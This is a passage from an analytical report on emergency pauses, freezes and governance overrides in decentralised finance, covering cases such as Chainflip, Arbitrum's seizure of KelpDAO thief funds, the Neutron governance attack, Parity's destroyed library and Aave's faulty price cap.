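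Early news coverage understated the size and duration of the theft. The Block first reported a loss of $4.86 million, an attack that took under ten minutes, and a Bitcoin vault that was apparently unaffected. The ten minutes covered only the Ethereum theft and the laundering that followed. Two days later, Chainflip put the loss at about $12.6 million and said the thefts had started half an hour earlier. A dataset entry from the first day would have omitted about 60% of the loss and made the response look 30 minutes faster than it was.

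### Pauses that could not stop the thief

Chainflip apparently kept losing funds after the pause. Its list of stolen funds includes a second bitcoin transfer, of 10.48 BTC. The Block had noticed a transfer of about 10.5 BTC from an old vault address at 11:24, nearly three hours after the pause, and interpreted it as Chainflip moving money to safety. The amounts match so closely that this was almost certainly the second theft, worth about $600,000 at that morning's prices.

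The pause switched off swaps, deposits and withdrawals, which all go through the protocol. It cannot stop someone who can sign with the vault's key, because they can move funds without the protocol. Replacing the keys helps, but nobody can change the key to an existing Bitcoin address, so coins at an old address remain exposed until someone moves them. Chainflip needed to pause the protocol, replace the keys and empty the old addresses, but the thief seems to have emptied them first.

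THORChain had suffered a very similar attack six months earlier. The attacker was a node operator, THORChain's equivalent of a validator, who had joined two days before and exploited a flaw in the way operators jointly sign transfers. According to THORChain's first report, the attacker took about $10.7 million from one of its five vaults. The network has an automatic solvency checker, which compares each vault's recorded balance with its actual holdings. Trading and outgoing transfers stopped within eight minutes, according to the news site Blockworks.

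That is far quicker than Chainflip's 110 minutes from first theft to pause, but it was still too slow for the vault under attack, which lost about $10 million before the network could respond, according to THORChain's second report. The other four vaults lost nothing. The quick stop may have helped protect them, but so may the decision to spread the money over five vaults, which limits the loss from any one compromised vault even if no alarm goes off. THORChain describes its response as partly automatic and partly manual, so the solvency checker doesn't explain all of the speed.

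Radiant's attackers also stole signing power by compromising hardware wallets, which are meant to keep keys safe. Its council paused the protocol on Arbitrum, BNB Chain and Base by 17:40, and removed the compromised signers from the multisig by 22:10. So the multisig may still have included keys the attackers controlled for up to four and a half hours after the pause.

Elem and Talmon argue that the council coordinated its response better than a simple group of keyholders might have. The case doesn't show this, because there is no similar attack on a protocol without a council to compare it with. The 114 minutes are also hard to judge without knowing when the first alert came or how much money was left to steal at that point.

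By contrast, a pause can shut out a thief who is exploiting a flaw in a smart contract, because the thief has to keep using that contract. K3 Capital's vault had such a flaw. Its pricing formula ignored collateral below a set amount, so the attackers could make small deposits that didn't count towards the price, exchange them for the vault's other holdings and cash out at a growing profit. Others copied the attack almost immediately and the vault was empty within minutes, according to Molly White, who keeps a running record of crypto failures. K3's pause came 40 minutes after the first transactions and protected almost nothing.

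Cork's pause took longer, about an hour from the alert, but was more useful. The attacker had already drained one market, but the team, with help from the volunteer security group SEAL 911, paused the others before they were drained too. As with Balancer's v6 pools, the pause mainly protected money that the thieves had not yet reached. A slow pause can therefore be worthwhile for a protocol with many separate markets or pools, but nearly worthless for a single vault.

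### Outside firms, users, staff and automatic rules

Alarms from outside security firms worked best where the firm had a direct connection to the pause. Hypernative had one at Balancer, and the v6 pools stopped within about 20 minutes. At Chainflip, a bot run by the security firm Decurity was the first to publish details of the Ethereum theft, according to The Block. Public posts like this help only if someone with access to the controls reads them. The team member who raised the alarm at 07:41 may have seen Decurity's post. If so, Decurity deserves some credit for that response too.

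User reports tend to come late because users usually notice an attack by its effects. The user report at Chainflip came 69 minutes after the first theft, but it got a faster response than any earlier warning. This is a good reason to let users report incidents through the same system as staff. That system has to withstand false reports from pranksters and from attackers who want to cause a pause, which is easier if a report only alerts a person, who then decides whether to pause.

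Staff judgement is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. The clearest example is from outside DeFi, the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Binance controls its customers' funds, so the alarm had to reach the companies that could freeze the stolen tokens rather than a smart contract. An analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, told a panel that his team received an automated alert in the first hour. The National's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) reports that the transfers could have been Binance moving money between its own wallets, and that people had to decide they probably weren't.

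By then the thieves had moved most of the money to other blockchains, which took about 20 minutes. But Tether and Circle began freezing tokens within an hour. Token issuers and blockchain networks eventually froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the stolen money.

At Chainflip the same approach recovered nothing from the Ethereum theft. Two minutes after the theft, the attacker began exchanging the stolen dollar-pegged tokens for ETH, which no company can freeze. By 07:19 the proceeds were in Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' funds to hide their origin. An hour of human judgement was much too slow to save the $4 million in dollar-pegged tokens that Chainflip lost, although it was fast enough to save billions at Binance, perhaps because such a large sum is hard to exchange quickly without moving the market.

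Of the triggers here, only automatic rules could stop a theft that fits into one transaction, and only if they act before the transaction takes effect. THORChain's solvency checker can't do that, because the balances it compares match until money is missing. Elem and Talmon describe a newer system that can, the Credible Layer, made by the company Phylax. Developers specify conditions that should never occur in their protocol. The sequencer, the operator that orders a network's transactions, simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of those conditions.

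One such condition is that a single transaction must not make a healthy loan open to liquidation. The lending protocol Euler, which lost $197 million in March 2023 when it had no immediate override, later adopted a condition on account health. Linea, a blockchain network connected to Ethereum, built the system into its sequencer in January 2026. Replays of past attacks are better evidence of how well automatic rules work than adoption, which doesn't show that the system has stopped an attack.

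Elem and Talmon write that the Credible Layer produces no false positives by design, but this is true only in the sense that the software applies each condition exactly. A condition that is too strict will still block legitimate users. Developers also have to anticipate the harm. A condition on account health might stop a flawed lending contract from wiping out its users in one transaction, but it would not have protected Chainflip, where every stolen coin left with a valid signature.

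## Case reports on authority: who may stop the system, and who takes that power over

An alarm is useful only if someone has the power to act on it. On Arbitrum One, a network built on top of Ethereum, that power belongs to a security council of twelve members, nine of whom must sign to approve an action. In April 2026 the council used it to take 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, from the address of a thief who had robbed the protocol KelpDAO. Users thanked the council on Arbitrum's forum, but several also asked why it had no published rules for such a seizure, since the same method could empty any address on the network.

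### How Arbitrum's council took the thief's ETH

On 18 April, a thief attacked KelpDAO's bridge and took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. rsETH is a token that is supposed to be backed by ETH. According to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026), the thief deposited much of it on Aave as collateral to borrow ETH, which left Aave with about $190 million in bad debt. The thief then held some ETH at an address on Arbitrum One.

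Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum One through a contract called the Inbox. They normally identify their real sender, so nobody can order a payment from someone else's account. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the council added a function to the Inbox that let it name any address as the sender. The council then sent a message with the thief's address as the sender, transferring the ETH to a holding address, and restored the original code. All of this happened in one Ethereum transaction, so nobody else could use the altered Inbox.

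Arbitrum called this a freeze, although it was technically a transfer. The distinction matters if the wrong people gain this power, because someone who can only block an address can lock up its owner's money but can't take it.

The council acted at 11:26pm New York time on 20 April, which was 03:26 UTC on 21 April. Arbitrum's forum post gives the New York date as 21 April, almost certainly by mistake. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* cites Arbitrum's announcement on X for the 20 April date, and The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26am on 21 April, before the time in the forum post.

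The council froze the funds two to three days after the theft, although one forum user praised it for acting "within hours". Another suggested that a delay of days would be a reason to re-examine the signing threshold or the monitoring. The delay did little harm on Arbitrum One only because the thief had left the ETH where it was. Even so, the council secured only about a quarter of the value stolen.

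### Whether the council should have this power

A vote would have been much too slow, and it would have warned the thief to empty the address. Binance later asked Arbitrum's token holders to return other frozen assets, in a proposal posted on 5 November 2026. Voting was due to close on 4 December, with a delay of at least 18 days to follow, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). At that pace, a vote that began on the night of the April freeze would have taken effect around 6 June.

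The council had other points in its favour. Arbitrum said that law enforcement had provided information about the thief's identity and that no other user was affected. The council also left the next step to token holders, who had to approve any release of the ETH by voting through ArbitrumDAO. One forum user pointed out that the council's existence was public knowledge.

Critics mostly accepted the result but objected to the lack of rules. Forum users wanted to know when the council may act, who may ask it to, and how soon a vote must follow. One complained that Arbitrum had not disclosed whether outside authorities were involved. Arbitrum had said on X that law enforcement provided input, but didn't make clear whether the police had requested the freeze or only supplied information. Robby Greenfield, who supported the freeze, asked what would stop the council from adding the same function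 again for another purpose.

Another user replied, in effect, that the council already had the right kind of power because it could act "within a narrow scope". The council did act narrowly, but its power was much broader. It could have named any sender, and only its members' restraint confined the action to the thief. The exchange protocol Curve gave its Emergency DAO far less power. According to Elem and Talmon, the Emergency DAO can stop the issue of new tokens or pause a reserve, but it can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. Bad judgement or a stolen key would do less damage there, but the Emergency DAO also could not have helped against KelpDAO's thief.

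Arbitrum's council used its power again six months later. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, it moved 8,426 ETH and 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, out of an address linked to the Binance theft, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. This time it acted within about a day of the theft. The second target was as clearly a thief as the first, so the case isn't evidence of abuse, but it shows that the council could repeat what had looked like an improvised rescue in April.

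Token issuers have already used their freezing powers on people and organizations other than thieves. In January 2026 Tether blocked $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, its largest freeze to that point. Elem and Talmon also list WLFI's $107 million blacklisting of the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. They compare the risk to a problem in constitutional law, where emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, as with the state of emergency that Israel has renewed since 1948. Token issuers are companies that reserve such powers in their terms, and a council that answers to token holders may behave differently. Still, the issuers' record is a reason to write down the permitted uses of an emergency power before somebody asks for a new one.

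### Who controlled the ETH afterwards

On 25 April, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and others proposed releasing the ETH to DeFi United, a joint effort to cover the losses. In a preliminary vote, 90.96% of the voting power supported the proposal and about 9% abstained. But on 1 May, lawyers for people with unpaid US court judgments against North Korea served ArbitrumDAO with a notice forbidding it to move the ETH. LayerZero, whose technology KelpDAO's bridge used, had said the North Korean group Lazarus was probably behind the theft.

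While the ETH was at the thief's address, nobody within a court's reach could have handed it over. The council moved it to an address the token holders controlled, which gave the creditors someone to pursue. The creditors' notice, reproduced in the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP*, identifies that address. The thief's identity also became awkward for the rescuers, because the council had relied on law enforcement's information about it, while Aave's US company, Aave LLC, argued in court that the link to Lazarus was unproven speculation.

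On 8 May the court allowed a vote on transferring the ETH to Aave LLC, which would be bound by the same restrictions. It left every other question open, including whether the creditors could claim the money, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. Three days later, Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) asked token holders to approve the transfer. The original plan was to send the ETH to a multisig that needed signatures from three of four organisations. Under the new plan, a single company would hold the ETH and a judge would decide whether the company could use it.

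The proposal explained that a vote against it would leave the ETH in the holding address, so the vote did not test the freeze itself. That hardly matters when the target is a thief. But if the council took an innocent user's money and refused to give it back, the user would need someone to propose a release and win a vote on it. At the pace of the Binance proposal, that would take nearly seven weeks.

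### How attackers buy the power to override

In September 2026, somebody paid $20,200 for control of the governance of Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the buyer acquired enough governance tokens to pass a vote that handed over two applications, Astroport and Drop. Their contracts held $9.5 million, about 470 times the price of the tokens.

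This ordinary vote gave the attacker the same kind of control as an emergency upgrade. The attacker had followed the chain's own procedure, so Neutron's voters were no safeguard. Neutron paused shortly after the attack, and the validators of the Cosmos Hub, a larger blockchain connected to it, then halted their network for about 24 hours. During the halt, they moved about 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's currency, from the attacker's wallet to a multisig held by companies that run validators.

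The attacker still got $1.8 million out to Ethereum, about 89 times what the tokens cost, so stopping four-fifths of such a theft will not deter the next buyer. The Hub's halt also shows that a protocol needs someone outside its own voting system who can stop it, because whoever wins the vote also controls any pause that depends on voting. But the outsider may only be able to intervene very broadly. Everyone on the Cosmos Hub lost a day's use of their network because of a vote on a different one.

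The end of active development probably made Neutron easier to capture. When a project winds down, its governance token loses value and fewer people follow its votes, but money can remain in the contracts. Money also stayed in Balancer's old pools, but the power to pause them had expired, whereas the power at Neutron survived and became cheap to buy. Closing a project safely therefore requires getting the money out before the people who look after it leave.

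A network still in use can also be cheap to control relative to what it holds. A token-holder vote to change Arbitrum's Inbox needs 150 million ARB in favour to reach quorum. *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), a machine-written news report from Basis Desk, gives a price of $0.1566 per ARB for early November, which puts the cost of that many tokens at about $23.5 million. Such a vote can move money from any address, as the proposed return of Binance's assets would. The address linked to the Binance theft held enough ARB for about half the quorum before the council emptied it.

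In practice such a takeover would be much harder than at Neutron. Buying 150 million ARB would push up its price, opponents would have weeks to vote against the proposal, and the delay of at least 18 days would give users time to withdraw. All of these defences depend on the process being slow, but emergency powers are meant to work quickly.

An attacker can use a flash loan to borrow enough governance tokens to approve a proposal, but only if the protocol counts tokens acquired a moment earlier. If the protocol also carries out the decision immediately, the attacker can take the money before anyone can respond. Emergency votes are therefore especially dangerous without a timelock, which delays execution after approval. Elem and Talmon cite work by Qian that attributes more than $300 million in losses to flash loans, manipulation of votes held outside the blockchain, and the use of tokens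 to coerce other holders.

The damage from a takeover would depend on what the emergency power can do. If it can only pause withdrawals for two days, whoever captures it can cause a costly nuisance or demand payment to stop. If it can replace code or transfer balances, they can take everything. Protocols could let a small group pause the system quickly and require a slow vote for anything that moves money, but Arbitrum's council holds both powers.

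Some people intervene without any authority. On 6 September 2026, somebody withdrew 3,998.5 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network and left a message claiming to be "whitehats", or well-meaning hackers. The network halted. The takers set out to negotiate over the bitcoin, and after talks they returned 3,400 and kept about 600, or 15%, worth $48 million. White thinks the bitcoin they kept was probably a reward. Arbitrum's council had also moved coins without their holder's consent, but it had a mandate and put the money where its members could not spend it.

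### What made people accept an intervention

The interventions differ in who approved the next step and who held the money. A dash in the table means the accounts cited here describe no later vote on the money.

| Intervention | Who acted first | Later approval | Who held the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui, May 2025 | Validators | 90.9% of stake | Multisig of Cetus, the Sui Foundation and OtterSec |
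| StakeWise, November 2025 | Multisig of seven stakeholders | – | Address controlled by token holders |
| Arbitrum, April 2026 | Security council | 90.96% in a preliminary vote | Holding address, with a transfer to Aave LLC proposed |
| Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Validators | – | Multisig of companies that run validators |
| Arbitrum, October 2026 | Security council | Quorum reached by 2 December | Holding address |

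Sui went furthest in separating the emergency freeze from the final decision about the money. After validators froze $162 million of the $220 million stolen from Cetus, the exchange asked for a vote on a network upgrade to recover the frozen funds. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, abstained to stay neutral, and votes in favour represented 90.9% of the stake.

This was better than a freeze with no vote, but it was not an independent review. Votes counted in proportion to stake, the coins that back the validators, so some of those who had imposed the freeze were probably also judging it. The Foundation, Cetus (the victim) and OtterSec (a security firm) shared control of the multisig that received the money, so the Foundation did not stay out of the matter entirely. An abstention shows neutrality only if the reason is known. On Arbitrum, for example, one delegate,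 a participant who votes on behalf of token holders, abstained because of the legal risk.

A vote can also authorise a power in advance. VeChain's community approved a list of blocked addresses in December 2019, after a theft, and its validators enforce it. The exchange Bybit surveyed 166 blockchains and counted 16 with active functions for freezing funds and another 19 that could add them with fairly small changes. VeChain objected to Bybit's claim that it had "hidden freezing capabilities", because a vote had authorised the list and no single administrator controlled it. The vote does give the list a different authority from one administrator's decision, but it is weak evidence of consent to blocking a new address years later, unless voters also approve each addition.

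StakeWise's emergency multisig had seven stakeholders, one of which was the core team. After the Balancer theft, the multisig destroyed the stolen StakeWise tokens in the thief's wallet and issued replacements to an address controlled by token holders, recovering $20.7 million. The team then started a vote to renounce this power. Renouncing it is a more convincing promise of restraint than a statement of good intentions, because nobody could misuse the power afterward.

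StakeWise recovered its tokens only because it still had an emergency power. If it gives that power up, the next theft may succeed completely. Elem and Talmon suggest a compromise in which delegated bodies need regular reauthorisation and a pause expires only once the code has passed specified security tests. This keeps the power available while there is reason to think it necessary, though somebody still has to judge the tests.

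Published criteria would at least let outsiders check a council's decision against its own rules. In January 2026, a month after Gnosis Chain's fork, the chain's co-founder Friederike Ernst listed factors the team might consider before intervening again, including the type and novelty of the exploit, previous audits, and the share of the chain's deposits affected. Elem and Talmon then proposed turning such factors into a weighted score with thresholds announced before any incident.

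With a fixed threshold for the share of deposits, thieves would know how much they could steal without provoking a response. The threshold would also favour users of large protocols over equally innocent users of small ones. A council could avoid the first problem by publishing the factors without exact thresholds, but it would then keep most of its discretion. Arbitrum's users asked for rules on who may request an action and how soon a vote must follow, which would give thieves less to exploit.

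It is hard to tell how much any of these procedures contributed to acceptance, because in every case in the table the people intervening took money from a thief or attacker, and most of those affected probably wanted it back. The votes on Sui and Arbitrum both had around 91% support, although a major interested party had publicly stood aside only on Sui. KelpDAO and Aave Labs, which both had losses to cover, co-wrote the Arbitrum proposal. A harder test of procedure would be an intervention that followed every rule and lost users' money, or one that harmed an innocent person.

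### What 271 posts show about public opinion

Elem and Talmon tried to measure acceptance directly. They collected up to 20 forum and Twitter posts about each of seven interventions, and added three sets of general Twitter discussion. They scored each post from −1 to +1 using VADER, a program that mainly looks up the emotional tone of words. The overall average was +0.028, which they interpret as a sign that communities tend to accept emergency interventions.

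| Topic | Posts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| StakeWise | 20 | +0.210 |
| Liqwid | 20 | +0.204 |
| Flow | 20 | +0.167 |
| BNB | 20 | +0.095 |
| Anchor | 20 | −0.004 |
| Gnosis and Balancer | 3 | −0.034 |
| Aave | 20 | −0.201 |
| Recovery, general | 50 | +0.236 |
| Emergency pauses, general | 50 | −0.128 |
| DeFi hacks, general | 48 | −0.267 |

The result is close to zero and depends on the averaging method. +0.028 is the plain mean of the ten rows, so the three posts about Gnosis count as much as the 50 about recovery. If every post counts equally, the average is about +0.007. Without the general discussions, which make up more than half the posts, it is about +0.076. None of these figures supports a claim that communities clearly approve or disapprove.

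The scores also measure tone rather than approval. "The council stopped a vicious attack" is praise, but most of its words are negative. A sarcastic "Great, now nine strangers can help themselves to my savings" would probably score well. The paper calls the posts "representative" without explaining how they were chosen, so they may not be typical. It also dates the BNB discussion to May 2025, but the chain halt it describes took place in October 2022, so either the date is wrong or the posts are about something else.

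In the general discussions, posts about recovery were positive and posts about pauses were negative, as one would expect if people like getting money back more than they like the power to stop a protocol. But recovery posts probably also contain more cheerful words, regardless of what their writers think of emergency powers. StakeWise's high score is not evidence that renouncing the power made people more positive, since Liqwid scored almost the same and Elem and Talmon don't mention Liqwid renouncing any power.

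## Case reports on overrides that failed or caused the loss

An override can also fail after an authorized person uses it. Among the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon verified, the median success rate was 10.0% for those that stopped a protocol or a network, and 25.8% for those aimed at an account or a single function. Both averages were around 40%, so a few near-complete rescues must be pulling them up. Late alarms explain some of the poor results, but in the cases below, the problem was the override itself or the rules for using it.

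### A kill function that anyone could call

In November 2017 one user locked up 513,774 ETH, worth about $162 million, belonging to other people. The money was in 587 multisig wallets built with software from the company Parity, according to Parity's post-mortem as quoted by the security firm Sophos.

Each Parity multisig wallet held its owners' money but very little code. It ran the code of one shared contract, known as a library, for withdrawals and most other functions. The library's address was a constant in each wallet's code, so the owners could not switch to another library. *Smart Contracts Vulnerabilities* (Destefanis, Bracciali and colleagues) explains that the library was itself a working multisig wallet with a kill function, but nobody had set it up or named its owner.

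The user devops199 destroyed the library in two steps. At 14:33 UTC on 6 November, devops199 called the function that sets up a new wallet and became the library's sole owner. At 15:25, devops199 called the kill function, which triggered the library's self-destruct and erased its code. These times come from *Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017). The other wallets still held their ETH but could no longer send it, because the code for doing so was gone. About half an hour later, devops199 wrote "I accidentally killed it" in *anyone can kill your contract*, a report on Parity's GitHub page.

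Developers often let only a contract's owner trigger its self-destruct, as Seneviratne notes. Parity had this restriction too, but it gives no protection if anyone can become the owner. A kill function makes some sense in an ordinary wallet, where it closes only that wallet and pays out the remaining money before removing the code. In the library it served no purpose and was apparently there only because Parity had used a complete wallet as a library. Triggering it there disabled 587 wallets.

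A faster response on the day would not have helped, because Parity had no control over the library once it had an owner. But Parity could have prevented the loss with a single call during the 109 days the library had already been in use. Its developers had made that call for an earlier library with a similar bug. In August, a GitHub user recommended it for the new one, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated the advice as a suggested enhancement and left it for a later update.

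Destefanis and colleagues thought that only a hard fork could restore the wallets. In December 2017 Parity proposed a change to Ethereum that would let the creator of a self-destructed contract put new code at its old address. Hacking Distributed (2017) pointed out that the creator could choose any code. Anyone using a contract that could self-destruct would then have to trust its creator, even after checking the contract and finding it harmless. Parity's proposal would therefore have turned many existing kill functions into a way to replace a contract's rules. The Parity case makes MakerDAO's later decision to retire its emergency shutdown easier to understand, because a stop that nobody can undo is dangerous even when access to it is properly restricted.

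### A correction that had to wait for a vote

Compound had the opposite problem in September 2021. Its rules against hasty changes also prevented anyone from quickly correcting a mistake.

Compound was paying its depositors and borrowers rewards in COMP, its governance token. Proposal 62 set separate reward rates for the two groups. It passed by 729,781 votes to 0 and took effect on 29 September, according to Compound's newsletter. A bug in its code let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Kurt Barry, a smart contract specialist quoted by NewsBTC (2021), traced the bug to two places where the code had ">" instead of ">=".

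People noticed the bug within hours. The Block published *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) the same night, with a statement from Compound Labs, the company that developed the protocol, that deposits and loans were safe. But switching off the rewards required changing the protocol, and according to Blockworks, every change had to go through review, a vote and a timelock.

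The correction, Proposal 64, passed on 7 October by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and could take effect two days later, according to ForkLog (2021). The faulty payments could therefore continue for at least ten days. During that time, somebody moved more COMP into the faulty contract, according to a developer known as banteg. This may be why estimates of the loss differ. ForkLog gives $82 million, while Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* gives about twice as much.

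A timelock protects users only if somebody finds the fault before the delay ends. Proposal 62 took eight days from creation to execution, and nobody stopped it. Users then had to wait through a second delay while the money drained away.

An exemption from the timelock would have helped, but less than one might expect. Another proposal would have disabled all COMP rewards until a proper fix was ready. Arr00, who wrote it, cancelled it after the voting period because it would have made transactions fail and broken several outside applications that rely on claiming COMP. A guardian who disabled rewards on the first night would have broken those applications too, probably without knowing it, though that might still have been worth it to save $80 million. The more selective Proposal 64 restored normal rewards for most users, but some of those affected by the bug couldn't claim anything until a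 further patch.

Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, meanwhile resorted to asking people to return the tokens. He said they could keep 10%, and warned that Compound would otherwise report the payments to the US tax authorities as income. He soon called his message "bone-headed".

### A freeze with one way out

The Balancer theft of November 2025 also reached Sonic, where a protocol called Beets used a copy of Balancer's code. The attacker took about $3 million in stS, a token that represents staked S, Sonic's own currency.

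Sonic's team received an alert at 08:45 UTC on 3 November and turned to a security tool it had planned to introduce in a later upgrade, according to PANews. Elem and Talmon report that the freeze came within two hours. The response was reasonably quick by the standards of the incident datasets, and the team had clear authority to act, but the thief still got away with 78.5% of the money.

Merhej, Lei and Gingu (2026), in *The Notorious Bug Digest #6*, explain how the freeze worked. Every transaction on Sonic costs a small fee in S. The freeze reduced the account's balance of S to zero and prevented it from receiving more, so the thief could no longer pay to send a transaction. The thief also hadn't authorised any other account to move the stS, so the tokens seemed to be stuck.

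But the freeze blocked only the usual way of moving stS, and the thief still controlled the tokens. stS has a function called permit, which lets a holder sign a message authorising another account to move their tokens. Signing is free and doesn't require a transaction from the holder, because another account can submit the message and pay the fee. The thief signed a message authorising a second account, used that account to collect the stS, and sold it.

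PANews' *Balancer hackers used the Permit authorization to transfer 195 frozen STS tokens* (2025) dates the transfer to 11 November, eight days after the freeze. The team had a week to check whether the tokens could still move, and the permit function was in the token's public code, so speed was not the main problem.

In the Sonic forum discussion of *~27M S Reallocation to Beets V2 LPs Affected by the Balancer Exploit*, one user complained that the freeze had created a false sense of safety and removed the chance for a fork like Gnosis Chain's. The complaint about false safety seems fair. The claim about the fork is less certain, because Gnosis Chain needed about 30 days for its fork and the thief left Sonic after eight. Sonic's validators could have matched Gnosis Chain's recovery only if they had first blocked the stS more effectively.

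Sonic recovered 5,829,197 S, 21.5% of the loss, and BitPush's *Sonic Labs* reports that all the recovered tokens went to the victims. Because the freeze worked only on S, these tokens were probably in S rather than stS when it took effect. Beets proposed covering the rest of the loss with tokens that Sonic had set aside for promotional giveaways, but withdrew the proposal after users objected to the precedent it would set.

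### A price cap that liquidated sound loans

Nobody attacked Aave on 10 March 2026. One of its own safeguards caused the loss, by making sound loans look unsafe.

The loans used wstETH as collateral. This token represents a claim on stETH, which in turn stands for staked ETH, and it gains value against stETH as staking rewards accumulate. An attacker who could inflate the exchange rate between the two could borrow against value that didn't exist. Aave therefore capped the rate with a system called CAPO:

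cap = reference rate × (1 + maximum growth allowed since the reference date)

According to its *Post-Mortem* (2026), Chaos Labs, the risk management firm that ran the system, wanted to replace an old reference rate of 1.1572 with 1.2282, the true rate seven days earlier. But the smart contract allowed the reference rate to rise by no more than 3% every three days, so it rose only to 1.1919. The reference date had no such limit and was set to seven days earlier as planned. The cap therefore allowed one week of growth from a rate that was much too low.

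| | Intended | Applied |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.2282 | 1.1919 |
| Reference date | Seven days earlier | Seven days earlier |
| Resulting cap | About 1.230 | 1.1939 |
| True exchange rate | About 1.229 | About 1.229 |

The intended cap in the table assumes the same allowance for growth. It would have been just above the true rate and affected no one. The cap that Aave actually applied lowered the value of the collateral by about 2.85%. A loan with a health factor of 1.02 dropped to about 0.99, low enough for bots to liquidate it. Bots liquidated 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts, most of which used a setting that allows larger loans when the collateral and the debt have closely linked prices. These users had thin margins because the prices of wstETH and ETH rarely move far apart.

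The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) put the accounts' combined losses at $26 million, which was the value of the collateral sold. Most of that went towards paying off the borrowers' own debts, so the liquidators' gain is a better measure of the harm. They gained about 499 ETH, or roughly $1 million, including 382 ETH from buying the collateral at the false price. Aave recovered 141.5 ETH through refunds from a service that assembles blocks, and planned to pay the remaining compensation from its treasury.

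The 3% limit was itself a safeguard against sudden changes to the cap. Without it, the update would have been correct. Both safeguards worked as written, but together they caused the damage. The problem had probably never come up before because, according to a follow-up from Chaos Labs, nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year. The rate needed to rise by 6.1%, which would have taken three updates over at least six days.

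Chaos Labs took responsibility but described the failure as a rare edge case rather than a flaw in the design. *Post-Mortem* (2026), by LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, is more critical of the software that produced the update. The limit was a known, fixed property of the contract, and this was the first update from a newly deployed automated agent. Testing the update on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed the problem. No one reviewed the update manually, and it took effect one block after the agent submitted it, according to Rekt's *Aave*.

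LlamaRisk's view is more convincing, because checking that the new cap was above the current exchange rate would have prevented the incident. Chaos Labs has since promised to add almost the same check. LlamaRisk does have an interest here, since it used its report to ask for the right to co-sign such updates. It also described a second safeguard that malfunctioned in February 2026. This automated tool was supposed to encourage repayment by raising a component of Aave's interest rates when borrowers had taken nearly all the available ETH. LlamaRisk found that the tool instead lowered that component and kept it below its stated minimum for more than 125 hours.

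Aave's users asked for another automatic stop, which would pause liquidations if a reported rate fell abnormally. Chaos Labs replied that this could interfere with the cap, which sometimes has to be below the market rate to reject a manipulated price. This is a good objection to a rule that compares the cap with the market rate, but a weaker one to a rule that compares each new rate with the last one Aave used. When someone inflates the market rate, a working cap keeps Aave's rate from rising, but it shouldn't make the rate drop by 2.85% in one step. The second rule would still wrongly pause liquidations after a real drop, for example if ETH stakers suffered heavy penalties, and Aave would then be unable to liquidate loans that had become unsafe.

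### Why "stopped" is not the same as "safe"

After the liquidations, Chaos Labs cut the limit on borrowing wstETH to 1 token in both affected markets. This prevented new loans at the wrong rate but didn't disable liquidations. Existing borrowers were safe only after someone corrected the reference rate by hand.

A partial pause can also hurt the users it is meant to protect. The borrower in the first section put up $10,000 of ETH as collateral for a $6,000 loan. Suppose the protocol comes under attack, and its guardians pause deposits and repayments but not liquidations. ETH then falls until the collateral is worth $7,400 and the health factor is 0.987. Normally the borrower could repay $500 to raise the health factor to about 1.08. During the pause, the contract rejects that payment but lets a liquidator repay $3,000 of the loan and receive $3,150 of the borrower's ETH, if the bonus is 5%.

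The borrower loses $150 without being careless, because the pause blocked their only defence while liquidations continued. If the collateral falls to $7,125, a liquidator can repay the entire loan and the borrower's loss doubles to $300. Pausing liquidations as well would protect the borrower, but at the lenders' expense if the price keeps falling. Stopping new borrowing and withdrawals while still accepting repayments is usually the least harmful option, because a repayment makes both sides safer, but it may not be if the bug is in the repayment function.

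Restarting can cause the same harm as a badly chosen pause. Prices move while a protocol is stopped, so many loans may be open to liquidation when it restarts. If every function comes back at once, bots will liquidate loans before most borrowers know the protocol is running again. Reopening repayments some hours before liquidations gives borrowers a chance to repay, but lenders carry the risk of losses for those extra hours.

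### Repairs and what they cost

Splitting the power to pause from the power to resume is a fairly simple fix. One or two people can then stop the protocol quickly, while a larger group checks that it is safe to restart. A careless keyholder or a thief with a stolen key can still cause an unnecessary stop, but neither can restart a faulty contract. The drawback is that false alarms stop the protocol for longer. If resuming required a vote as slow as Compound's, one mistaken pause could lock users out for more than a week.

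Flow, another blockchain, offers some evidence that a staged restart is practical. In December 2025 its validators halted the network after an attacker created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. Elem and Talmon report that the network then resumed for nearly everyone, with restrictions on just 1,060 addresses, under 0.01% of all accounts. A governance council destroyed the counterfeit tokens within limits that the validators had approved. This description relies on Flow's own post-mortem, which is not a neutral source on how well the recovery went, and the initial halt still affected everyone on the network.

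Designers can also limit a pause to one use and have it expire after a few days unless token holders renew it. This limits the harm from a stolen key and keeps a temporary measure from becoming permanent. But a thief who knows the rules can provoke the team into using its only pause on a minor attack, or wait for the pause to expire. Balancer's pause windows had a related weakness because they expired on a fixed date.

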